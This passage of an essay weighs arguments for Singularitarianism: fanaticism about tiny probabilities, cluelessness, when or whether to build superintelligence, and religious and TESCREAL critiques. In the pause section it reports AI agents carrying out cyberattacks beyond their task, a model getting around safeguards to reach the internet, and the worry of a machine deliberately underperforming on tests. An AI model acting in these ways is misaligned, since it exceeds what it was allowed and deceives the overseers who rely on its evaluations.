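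Others have proposed ignoring any probability below some threshold. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, because a healthy man of 56 does not worry about dying in the next day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested about one in two quadrillion. Bostrom's one in a hundred million is far below Buffon's threshold and far above Monton's, so we can't use the rule to decide whether to ignore it without first justifying a threshold.

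Any threshold has strange effects when many people act. Suppose that each of eight billion people could press a button that lowers the risk of extinction by one in ten billion. If everyone ignores chances smaller than one in a billion, nobody presses, although together they could have cut the risk by 80 percentage points. The effect of the rule also depends on how people describe outcomes. The chance that a house burns down this year may be one in 3,000, but the chance that it burns down in any particular second is less than one in ten billion, so someone who applies the rule to each second separately would never buy insurance.

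Every position on tiny chances of huge payoffs has problems. Recklessness, which accepts such gambles, would help the Singularitarian, but also anyone else who promises enough. If infinite rewards count, a religious missionary can promise more than any number of galaxies could provide. So the safest way to defend the argument is to show that it doesn't depend on tiny chances.

### Is the chance tiny?

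Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued that the chance of a large effect was not tiny. Progress in AI has made the first step of their argument much stronger, since it is no longer eccentric to think that somebody may build superintelligence within decades.

But the chance that superintelligence arrives is not the chance that one donor affects it. To see the difference, suppose that the probability of superintelligence this century is one in two. Suppose also that all research on making it benevolent will cost $1 billion and has a one in a hundred chance of turning a disaster into a success. A gift of $100,000 pays for one ten-thousandth of that research, so its share of the chance is

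1/100 × 1/10,000 = one in a million.

With eight billion people alive, this is worth an expected 8,000 lives, or one life for every $12.50, although the gift will almost certainly make no difference.

People often act on smaller chances when they belong to a larger effort. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that an average American voter had about a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Voting can still be worthwhile, because the votes together decide a result that may affect hundreds of millions of people. Similarly, a donor to AI safety can regard her gift as a small part of a project that has a reasonable chance of succeeding.

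The comparison with voting fails if the one-in-a-hundred chance is a guess. The voter knows that votes decide elections, and pollsters can estimate how close the result will be, but nobody has seen a safety project prevent a superintelligence from killing everyone. GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* argues that people should be more hesitant to act when the reasoning behind a probability is shakier, even if the probability is the same. A strict believer in expected value would say that the probability should already account for every doubt. In practice, someone who cannot tell whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a million can still use either number in the calculation.

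The fanaticism objection to Singularitarianism is therefore weaker than it first seems. If there is good evidence that the whole field can succeed, a donor's small share in that success is no stranger than a voter's share in an election result. Otherwise, Karnofsky's objection applies, and the donor can discount the estimate without a special rule about tiny probabilities.

### Cluelessness

Both sides have so far assumed that the donor can at least tell whether her gift does more good than harm. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examined the worry that people cannot know the overall effects of what they do. Some unknown effects should not trouble anyone. Helping a man across the road may delay a driver and so change which child he later conceives. That child could become a tyrant, but the delay is just as likely to prevent a tyrant's birth, so the two possibilities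 cancel.

Other effects don't cancel so neatly, because we have reasons to expect both good and harm and no agreed way to weigh them. Malaria nets save children, which may increase or reduce later population growth, and a larger population may help or harm later generations. Research on safe AI may prevent a catastrophe or bring it closer. Greaves called this complex cluelessness.

One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single one. The project that might lower or raise the risk of extinction had an expected value of 800 lives if its chance of helping was 55 per cent, and −800 if that chance was 45 per cent. A donor who thinks any figure between 45 and 55 per cent is reasonable has no basis for calling the project good or bad.

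The nets save 20 lives directly, but that doesn't necessarily make them better. If their long-term effects could reasonably be worth anything from −100 to 100 lives, their total lies between −80 and 120, which overlaps with the range for the other intervention. Adding another ten lives to the nets would leave the ranges overlapping almost as much, so a small advantage wouldn't settle the comparison as it would in a tie.

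Anthony DiGiovanni went further in *The Challenge of Unawareness for Impartial Altruist Action Guidance* (2025), arguing that people have not even thought of many of the ways their actions could affect the distant future, so they cannot list the possibilities and give each a probability. He concluded that someone who cares equally about everyone, wherever and whenever they live, may get no guidance about what does the most good. An early Singularitarian, for example, might have funded AI research to hasten a benevolent superintelligence and later come to think that the research had endangered everyone.

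A defender of the Singularitarian argument can answer that best guesses have often worked in other fields. Investors, generals and doctors all act without knowing everything that could happen, and some do much better than others. But they find out within months or years whether they were wrong. People who try to improve the world a million years from now get no such feedback, although those who try to make next year's AI system safer get some.

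*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025) proposes setting aside the effects a person is clueless about and choosing by the others. A donor who did this could count the 20 children saved by the nets and ignore the distant consequences. She might also count a safety test that stops a particular AI system from helping somebody make a weapon. She could count 10¹⁶ future lives only if she had some reason to think her gift made them more likely on balance. Her choice depends heavily on which effects she groups together, since a benefit that is clear by itself can disappear when she considers it alongside its consequences.

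## Should superintelligence be built soon, later or not at all?

In the Principles, Yudkowsky wrote that humanity's best chance of survival lay in "creating the Singularity as fast as possible". In 2025, he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which they call on governments to ban attempts to build superintelligence everywhere. He still believed that people could build a superintelligence, that it would be powerful enough to decide the whole future, and that nobody would get a second try. But he no longer believed that anyone knew how to make it benevolent, and he had changed his mind about what governments should do.

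### As fast as possible

In 2000, Yudkowsky thought that delaying superintelligence would achieve nothing. He expected a later generation to face the same choice as his own, between a superweapon and a superintelligence. Meanwhile, many people alive in 2000 would die of old age. All four of his grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to live until the Singularity.

He was less sure of the outcome than this urgency suggests. He mentioned the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe is vast and old but shows no sign of other civilizations. He could think of no future for an intelligent species, from complete success to complete failure, that would explain their absence. He took the paradox as evidence that no species can stay at the human level forever, because some must have tried, with more discipline than humans have. Someone else might have taken it as a reason to go slowly, since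 something apparently happens to every species that gets this far.

The argument's weakest step is the claim that waiting leaves the options unchanged. If people can learn how to give a machine benevolent goals, a later generation will have a better option, because its superintelligence will be less likely to kill everyone. Yudkowsky had little reason to consider this while he expected a superintelligence to discover an objective good and act on it.

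### The Principle of Nonsuppression

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology, but he spoke out against even regulating it. He warned that a ban would leave the work to rogue states and lead to laws against AI, and he gave two other reasons for this Principle of Nonsuppression.

One was a bargain among people who disagree. He thought that for everyone who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably somebody who loves nanotechnology and expects AI to exterminate humanity. If they sabotage each other, both lose to organizations with less foresight. He compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each gain by betraying the other, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had.

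The other was distrust of human judgement. He thought that people, with their evolved emotions, cannot trust themselves to know better than those developing a technology. He compared suppressing a technology to steering a car by shooting out its tyres.

The principle still permits persuasion, and it allows Singularitarians to fight back against anyone who moves against them first. It protects only the development of a technology, not its spread. Yudkowsky wrote that the Allies could have handed victory to Hitler if they had refused to develop nuclear weapons, but he was "fully in favor" of stopping such weapons from spreading.

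This distinction is hard to apply to AI. A government can guard uranium, but a thief can copy a trained model, so the only sure way to stop a dangerous model from spreading may be not to train it. The bargain also works only if both sides would rather have both technologies than neither. Someone who thinks AI will kill everybody gains nothing when its builders promise to leave nanotechnology alone. And a builder who doesn't trust himself to decide what others may develop has at least as much reason to doubt his decision to develop something that could kill them.

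### From a race to a ban

Once Yudkowsky stopped assuming that a superintelligence would be benevolent, he had to build a Friendly AI before anyone built an unfriendly one. He had already been racing against the development of nanotechnology, and now he was also racing other AI researchers.

By 2023 Yudkowsky thought that humanity was losing. In an essay for *Time* that March, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. These proposals clearly contradict Nonsuppression. In their book, he and Soares argue that companies grow AI systems through training and do not understand the goals that result. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will kill everyone on Earth.

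| Period | What Yudkowsky recommended | What he believed about benevolence |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2000 | Create superintelligence as fast as possible. | A superintelligence will do what is right, if anything is. |
| From about 2001 | Build a Friendly AI before anyone builds an unfriendly one. | Designers have to supply benevolence, and a good team can. |
| From 2023 | Stop everyone from building superintelligence. | Nobody can supply it with present methods, or soon enough. |

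The last change also required a new belief about governments. If a ban only moves the work to rogue states, as Yudkowsky argued in 2000, it saves nobody, however dangerous AI is. A ban has become more practical since then. In 2011 the Singularity Institute thought it might build a Friendly AI for several million dollars a year, and no inspector could find every project of that size. The most capable systems now need huge data centres and chips that very few companies can make, which governments can count and inspect. If researchers find ways to train such systems on much less hardware, Yudkowsky's objection will become stronger again.

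As Bostrom (2026) describes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would cover advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms, and would have no end date. But he notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and that they suggest genetically engineered geniuses could help guide the transition. The Principles accept enhanced human brains as one route to the Singularity, so even the ban leaves open a slower version of Yudkowsky's original project.

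Yudkowsky's record is a reason to discount his confidence. He is now very sure that superintelligence would kill people, but in his youth he was just as sure that they should build it quickly. Still, his argument about training can be judged without trusting him, and many people who never shared his early hopes have reached a milder version of his conclusion. Even that version makes delay worth considering.

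### The price of a year

Each year 55 million people die, about 0.7 per cent of the eight billion now alive. If a benevolent superintelligence would end death at once, up to 0.7 per cent of people now alive would die because of a one-year delay in launching it. If only people now alive count, the delay is worth it when it lowers the chance that the machine kills everyone by more than 0.7 percentage points.

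A year's delay loses fewer lives in expectation if the machine is more dangerous. If it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, half of those 55 million deaths would be expected even without the delay. Reducing that chance by about 0.35 percentage points is then enough to justify waiting the year.

Let p be the risk at the start and s the fraction of it that a year of safety work removes. The delay pays if, approximately,

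s × p > 0.007 × (1 − p).

A year's delay that removes a tenth of the risk is therefore worthwhile if the risk is above about 6.5 per cent. If the delay removes only a hundredth of the risk, the risk must be above about 41 per cent. People who agree about how dangerous superintelligence is can still disagree about waiting because they have different expectations of how much researchers would learn about safety in the meantime.

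A superintelligence would not end death in a day. But even if it took ten years, building it a year later would still delay the end of death by a year, and about as many people would die because of the delay as if it worked immediately. The delay would cause fewer deaths if the superintelligence could prevent only some of them, or if medicine would have prevented some without it. Counting future generations makes these deaths almost irrelevant to the decision. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that a total utilitarian should accept a one-year delay to lower existential risk by as little as one in a billion.

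### Bostrom's surgery

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom leaves that reasoning aside and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than like Russian roulette, the comparison critics of AI companies often make. His reason is that everyone now alive will otherwise die, and about 170,000 people do so every day.

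His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left. With it, he supposes, everyone could have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the machine kills everyone immediately, launching it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

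which holds for any x below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

Hardly anyone proposes to launch superintelligence immediately or never, so in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* Bostrom asks when to launch it. He assumes that people die at a constant rate while they wait and that safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year. He counts the best date as the one that gives people now alive the most expected years of life.

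| Safety progress | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk | 50% risk | 95% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| Risk falls 1% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14 years |
| Risk falls 10% a year | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 15.5 years |
| Risk falls 50% a year | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 4 years | Wait 5 years |

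Waits are longest when progress on safety is moderate. They are short when progress is fast, because the danger soon passes, and when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

In this model, people should launch when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + λ),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and λ is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, λ is about 0.105, and people should launch once the chance that everyone dies is down to 19 per cent.

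Much of this urgency comes from the value of m₀. A constant annual death rate of one in 40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means that 2.5 per cent of people die in the first year of waiting. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to less than 0.8 per cent a year. The model therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay by a factor of more than three. With the actual death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less if we account for death rates rising as the people waiting grow older.

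### Refinements and objections

Bostrom then adds complications. If people value each year of life 3 per cent less than the one before it, distant centuries count for little and they should wait longer. With no safety progress and a 50 per cent risk, they should never launch. If life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now, they should wait less. Testing the system can also help, because the best policy is then to launch sooner if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. This helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

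Bostrom also argues that safety research will speed up once a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore advises reaching that point quickly and pausing briefly before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20 per cent. The risk falls by 10 per cent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months and 25 per cent for another year, before progress slows again. The best pause after AGI arrives is then about four months. If people could also bring AGI forward, the best time to launch would be 1.3 years from now.

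The advice assumes that somebody can stop at the right moment. A company that has raced towards AGI may have rivals only a few months behind, investors who expect a return, and a system that already helps to build its successor. If it cannot pause then, it has given up years of slower but useful safety research without getting the burst of progress that the pause was meant to allow. Bostrom admits that nobody fully controls the timing and that his results alone do not support any particular policy.

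He also concedes that medical progress without superintelligence could change the answer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a safe machine. He considers this more plausible if AGI is decades away. But Singularitarians expect AI to transform medicine, and some of that may happen before superintelligence. The case for rushing to build a dangerous superintelligence weakens as ordinary AI systems become able to cure more diseases.

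Different people should also want different launch dates. A man of 85 in a rich country has roughly a one in ten chance of dying within a year, and a child of ten has about one in ten thousand. If superintelligence will probably go well, a year's delay benefits the man only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about ten percentage points, while a hundredth of a point is enough for the child. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off, as many ethical theories do, favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. But these people might care more about their grandchildren's survival than their own.

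This was a common objection in the online discussion of the paper. One critic argued that Bostrom's choice of ethical framework determined his answer, and that existing people care about the future of humanity as well as their own lives. The critic thought almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived out a happy life. Bostrom replied that he had taken the side of future generations in earlier papers, and that it is useful to work out what follows from other moral views. This is a fair defence of the paper, but a reader who gives even modest weight to future generations should want to wait much longer than its tables suggest.

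In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he worried that AI would kill him before he reached 65. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. He also noted that selfish people who want to survive should accept larger risks than humanity as a whole. A selfish developer might therefore launch a system years earlier if a new safety technique halved its danger, so spreading the technique would not always make people safer.

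### Accelerate, pace or stop

Effective accelerationism, which emerged among technologists on Twitter in 2022, revived the old Singularitarian policy without the concern for Friendly design. Its adherents want AI to advance as fast as possible and consider attempts to restrain it the main danger. The investor Marc Andreessen, who shares much of this outlook, wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that slowing AI would lead to deaths, and that preventing AI from saving people is a form of murder. If the risk from AI is close to zero, the delay calculation supports him, because each year of waiting then leads to more deaths with almost no gain in safety.

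The Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, took the opposite side in its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Neither Bostrom's model nor the delay calculation includes the requirement for public support, which would let the public refuse even a safe superintelligence.

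The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. Two months later, the head of a leading AI company took up the phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He knew personally the harm that delay can do, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

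According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems had begun to help build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If two years halved it, the delay calculation would justify waiting whenever the risk was above about 3 per cent.

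Amodei proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they develop AI, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. He did not want a halt, or a slowdown that let China overtake the United States. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would make it harder for customers to misuse them, but it would not stop a company from using a dangerous system to build the next one.

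Governments were less enthusiastic. In the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. Both governments' reasons for refusing resemble Yudkowsky's warning in 2000 that restraint would hand the technology to a rival.

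The companies took some steps alone. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards to reach the internet. On 30 November, Anthropic delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model in research to improve later models. If the whole world waited six weeks, about 6.3 million people would die in that time, and the delay would have to lower the risk by up to 0.08 percentage points to be worthwhile. One company's delay probably leads to far fewer deaths, because its rivals keep working, but for the same reason it lowers the risk by less.

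On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan in which AI laboratories would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. This would give up part of what the early Singularitarians hoped for, but a machine only slightly better than the best scientists could still cure many diseases. The laboratories would need a reliable way to measure intelligence above the human level, which is difficult when people can no longer judge the answers. They would also have to detect a machine that deliberately did badly on the test.

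### How long would a pause have to last?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argued that the risk of building AI depends on what people do, and rejected the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the risk as constant, but it supports a long delay as well as a short one unless people can quickly learn what they need to know.

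Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead over China, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer of an agreement is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the race. Dario Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

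Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September, also called for a pause in some research on AI capabilities until companies could make it safe. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to a Japanese news report carried by HeadTopics (2026). Zvi, in *AI #195*, a weekly newsletter on AI, thought that AI able to overthrow governments might or might not arrive within a year. If they are right, people who want to wait for better safety research have very little time to arrange a delay.

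Opponents of a pause fear that it would never end. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, the LessWrong contributor wolajacy (2026) argues that rapid progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart. A pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little money and slow progress, and wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. Bostrom also warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban. But he lists the opposite danger too, that chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and AI would leap ahead when it ended. Such a leap would be less likely if the pause caused investment to collapse, so opponents cannot give both dangers full weight.

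Bostrom considers it safest for the leading developer to pause and use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause ends when a rival catches up, and it needs no new authorities to enforce it. It would probably be short, because he thinks the present leader is only a few months ahead. A government ban could last longer, but it might exempt the armed forces and so move the work into military projects. A worldwide ban would avoid that, but it could become permanent or lead to an oppressive system of enforcement.

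| Position | Policy | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Effective accelerationists | Build AI as fast as possible. | The danger is small, or restraint is worse. |
| Bostrom | Move quickly to AGI, then pause briefly. | Most safety progress comes once the system exists, and people can stop there. |
| Amodei | Slow down, but do not halt. | A year or two is enough to reduce the danger greatly. |
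| Lifland | Pause now and negotiate with China. | Safety takes many years, and China might agree. |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Ban superintelligence with no end date. | Present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. |

Most of these people think a benevolent superintelligence would be enormously valuable. They disagree mainly about how much safer each year of work would make it and whether rivals would wait. Researchers can improve the first estimate by measuring whether their methods work on stronger models, and governments can improve the second by testing whether China honours a small agreement. The last step, from strong models to a superintelligence, is much harder to test in advance.

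### Did the advocates speed it up?

In February 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

The journalist Keach Hagey describes these connections in *The Optimist* (2025), her biography of Altman. Peter Thiel was already supporting the Singularity Institute when Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were starting DeepMind, came to its Singularity Summit in 2010. Yudkowsky introduced them to Thiel, who became one of their first important investors. Musk later invested in DeepMind too, partly to monitor it, and was alarmed when Google bought the company in 2014. He and Altman helped found OpenAI the following year so that Google would not control the technology alone.

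Emails made public in a later lawsuit show that the reasoning of OpenAI's founders closely followed the old argument that superintelligence is coming anyway. Altman wrote to Musk in May 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. But a new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry, and Anthropic became another competitor even though its founders had left OpenAI partly because they wanted to be more careful.

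People who feared superintelligence helped to found companies that are now trying to build it, but this history does not show how much sooner superintelligence will arrive as a result. DeepMind might have found another investor within months. Much of the progress also came from elsewhere. For example, the neural network that transformed computer vision in 2012 came from Hinton's group at the University of Toronto and ran on chips made for video games. Without DeepMind and OpenAI, other companies would still have had these methods and a commercial reason to develop them.

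The movement also changed what the companies worried about. Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligence before he co-founded DeepMind, and the leading laboratories hired safety researchers who had learned of the problem from Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The world might have been in more or less danger if less worried people had built the same systems two years later, but nobody can compare the two histories. Biographies follow the people who met and made deals, so they can easily make those meetings seem more decisive than they were.

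The early advocates had also ruled out government intervention as a way to correct their mistake. Under the Principle of Nonsuppression, a Singularitarian who thought in 2010 that DeepMind was dangerous could try to convert its founders but not ask a government to stop them.

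## Is it a faith, or a claim to power?

Yudkowsky explained Nonsuppression by contrasting converting competitors with crushing them. Many critics have thought the religious word "converting" fitted, because they regard Singularitarianism as a faith whose believers expect salvation from a machine. Others object that a few people are making a decision that belongs to everyone and using the promise of a perfect future to excuse neglecting the present.

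### The rapture for nerds

A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the Singularity "the Rapture for nerds", according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction. Many American evangelicals imagine the Rapture as the moment when Christ takes the faithful up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. A Los Angeles Review of Books review of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, by Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow, describes MacLeod's phrase as dismissive and ironic, although the nerds in MacLeod's story turn out to be right.

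Horgan repeated the phrase in 2008. In remarks quoted in IEET's *Is The Singularity A Religious Doctrine?*, he called the Singularity "a religious rather than a scientific vision". His scientific objection was that copying a mind into a computer would require cracking the neural code, the rules by which brain activity becomes thought, and he believed this was by far the hardest problem in science. That is a serious difficulty for Kurzweil, who expects people to merge with machines, but it matters much less to a Singularitarian who expects programmers to build a superintelligence without copying anyone's brain.

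The scholar of religion Geraci worked out the comparison in detail in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), using mainly texts by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The last column below applies his comparison to Yudkowsky's Principles.

| | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypse | Moravec and Kurzweil | Yudkowsky's Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer. | Bodies limit the mind and then die. | People suffer and die, and are too stupid to stop it. |
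| What ends it | God, by a fixed plan | Evolution and technology, inevitably | People, who may fail |
| What follows | Glorified bodies in a purified kingdom | Minds in cyberspace, including copies of the dead | Endless growth for everyone, if it is possible |

The first two columns match closely. Kurzweil called his work a "spiritual quest". Geraci adds that not everyone thinks about robots this way. In Japan, Shinto priests performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, but nobody expected those robots to bring about the end of the world.

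Yudkowsky's version differs most in what brings the change about. The Principle of Ultratechnology excludes destiny and magic, and he distinguished technology from magic by whether someone does a thing by pressing a button or by chanting a spell. He suggested that anyone who wanted to bring about Armageddon should call himself an "Armageddonist". But the principle restricts the means, while Geraci's comparison is mostly about the hopes, so the comparison can still apply to someone who hopes for eternal life and uses only computers to pursue it.

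Geraci worries that religious hopes influence which research gets money and how the public thinks about robots, without anyone openly debating those hopes. He sets aside whether the predictions are accurate.

### Wanting it to be true

The Principles contain better evidence of a motive than most critics have cited. Yudkowsky wrote that he could look any abused child or starving beggar in the eye, because he was working to end all such suffering permanently. He said he didn't feel the ordinary guilt of being comfortable in a rich country, and that this was a nice feeling. He added, "All you have to do is try to help save the world." A person might keep a belief because it offers this much relief, whether or not it is true.

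A motive of this kind makes a believer's testimony less useful, but it does not make the belief less likely to be true. Suppose you give superintelligence a 20 per cent chance of arriving within thirty years, and then learn that a well-informed friend expects it. If she would expect it 60 per cent of the time when it was coming and 10 per cent of the time when it was not, your estimate should rise to 60 per cent. If her longing to live for ever raises that 10 per cent to 50, your estimate should rise only to 23 per cent. But her longing gives you no reason to go below 20 per cent.

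Yudkowsky made a similar point in the Scientific American interview, when Horgan asked why he was wrong to call the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky accused him of trying to predict facts about the world "by psychoanalyzing people". He said the way to find out whether there are goblins in the closet is to look, rather than ask what sort of person believes in them. Some people will be escapists whether or not a machine can improve itself, so their escapism is weak evidence about whether one can.

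This is a good answer for anyone who can examine the evidence. A donor who cannot judge AI research has to rely on other people's judgement, so it matters a great deal whether those people badly want a particular answer. It matters just as much that many sceptics would be embarrassed to believe in superintelligence, or would lose status if they did.

### Could anything have proved them wrong?

In 2015 the philosopher Floridi, in *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L*, attributed three dogmas to the "Church of Singularitarians": that superintelligence is likely in the foreseeable future, that it might dominate humanity, and that the present generation's main duty is to prevent it or make it benign. He called the view "irrefutable", like all views based on faith, and complained that its believers choose dates for the arrival of superintelligence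 that are too distant for them to be around when they pass.

In Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, the sceptic Michael Shermer distrusted prophets who expect the greatest event in history to happen in their own lifetime. He wished one of them would for once predict it for the year 7510.

Shermer's complaint fits Worley's FAQ of about 2001 much better than Floridi's does. The FAQ put the Singularity no later than about 2030, when Yudkowsky would be about 50. Worley also thought that by 2040 at the latest, computers should be able to find a Friendly AI by trying every possible program, if all else failed.

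The FAQ's explanation for a missed date is that an existential disaster probably prevented the Singularity. This can be tested, because people would notice a disaster of that size. If 2031 arrives with neither a Singularity nor a catastrophe, most of the Singularitarians Worley described will have been wrong. Claims about life after the Singularity are much harder to test. If nobody can predict what happens beyond it, as Vinge held, no evidence available beforehand can show that one vision of that life is better than another.

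Worley also invited criticism, allowing that Singularitarian ideas might have holes and asking critics only to read more than his FAQ first. He claimed that most Singularitarians attached little emotion to their beliefs and avoided the word "belief" altogether, but Yudkowsky's passage about guilt makes that hard to accept. Any movement can say that it welcomes doubt. Yudkowsky, the movement's principal author, gave better evidence of openness by publicly changing his mind about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent and whether anyone should build one soon. In the interview with Horgan, he said he had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had too many incompatible meanings, and that it was false to tell people they were on course for wonderful times.

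Horgan also asked Yudkowsky whether he was religious. He replied that people who make a mistake should say "Oops" instead of looking for ways they were partly right, and that humanity should do this with religion. He has largely followed this advice with his own early views, but he kept the beliefs that superintelligence will decide everything and that people will get only one chance. A critic could say that he replaced heaven with hell and changed nothing else. His later view does fit Floridi's three dogmas, but it is also consistent with his having found a mistake in one premise and none in the others.

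Critics of a faith can also be too sure of what will never happen, and Floridi's confidence now looks misplaced. He thought it laughable to worry about superintelligence, since nobody had any idea how to begin building true AI. He promised to eat a plate of aubergine, which he hates, if a program won the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest based on the Turing test, before July 2018, and none did. But in 2025 the researchers Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted by text with a human and with GPT-4.5 picked the machine as the human 73 per cent of the time, though this doesn't show that GPT-4.5 could think.

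### The TESCREAL critique

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped Singularitarianism with transhumanism, Extropianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, and named the group TESCREAL after the initials. Gebru's institute, DAIR, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an answer to why so many companies want to build AGI. Gebru and Torres trace the values behind that goal to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which tried to improve humanity by controlling who had children.

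Some of their evidence is about individual transhumanists. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society soon afterwards. Bostrom sent a racist email to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s and apologized for it in 2023. His 2002 list of existential risks also mentions "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, although he thought genetic engineering would make this irrelevant.

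Critics call this guilt by association. Karl Pearson, who developed the correlation coefficient, was a committed eugenicist, but that is no reason for scientists to stop calculating correlations. The history would matter more if the old attitudes survived in the new views, as Gebru and Torres believe they do.

The Principles support both sides. Yudkowsky called intelligence "the essence of morality", from which a reader could easily conclude that cleverer people matter more. But under Globalism he rejected the idea that anyone's fate should depend on their talents. He thought the differences between humans would be negligible to a superintelligence, and that a Friendly one would respect the choices of "all sentient minds". He made Globalism part of the definition partly because he feared that people who wanted a Singularity only for themselves would take over the word "Singularitarian". He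 feared outsiders would then "correctly" call Singularitarians Nazis.

In Asterisk, a magazine with links to effective altruism, Ozy Brennan accuses Torres of treating separate views as a single ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. According to Globaïa's summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, however, not everyone associated with these views holds all of them, and the paper's claim is about the ideologies behind the race to AGI.

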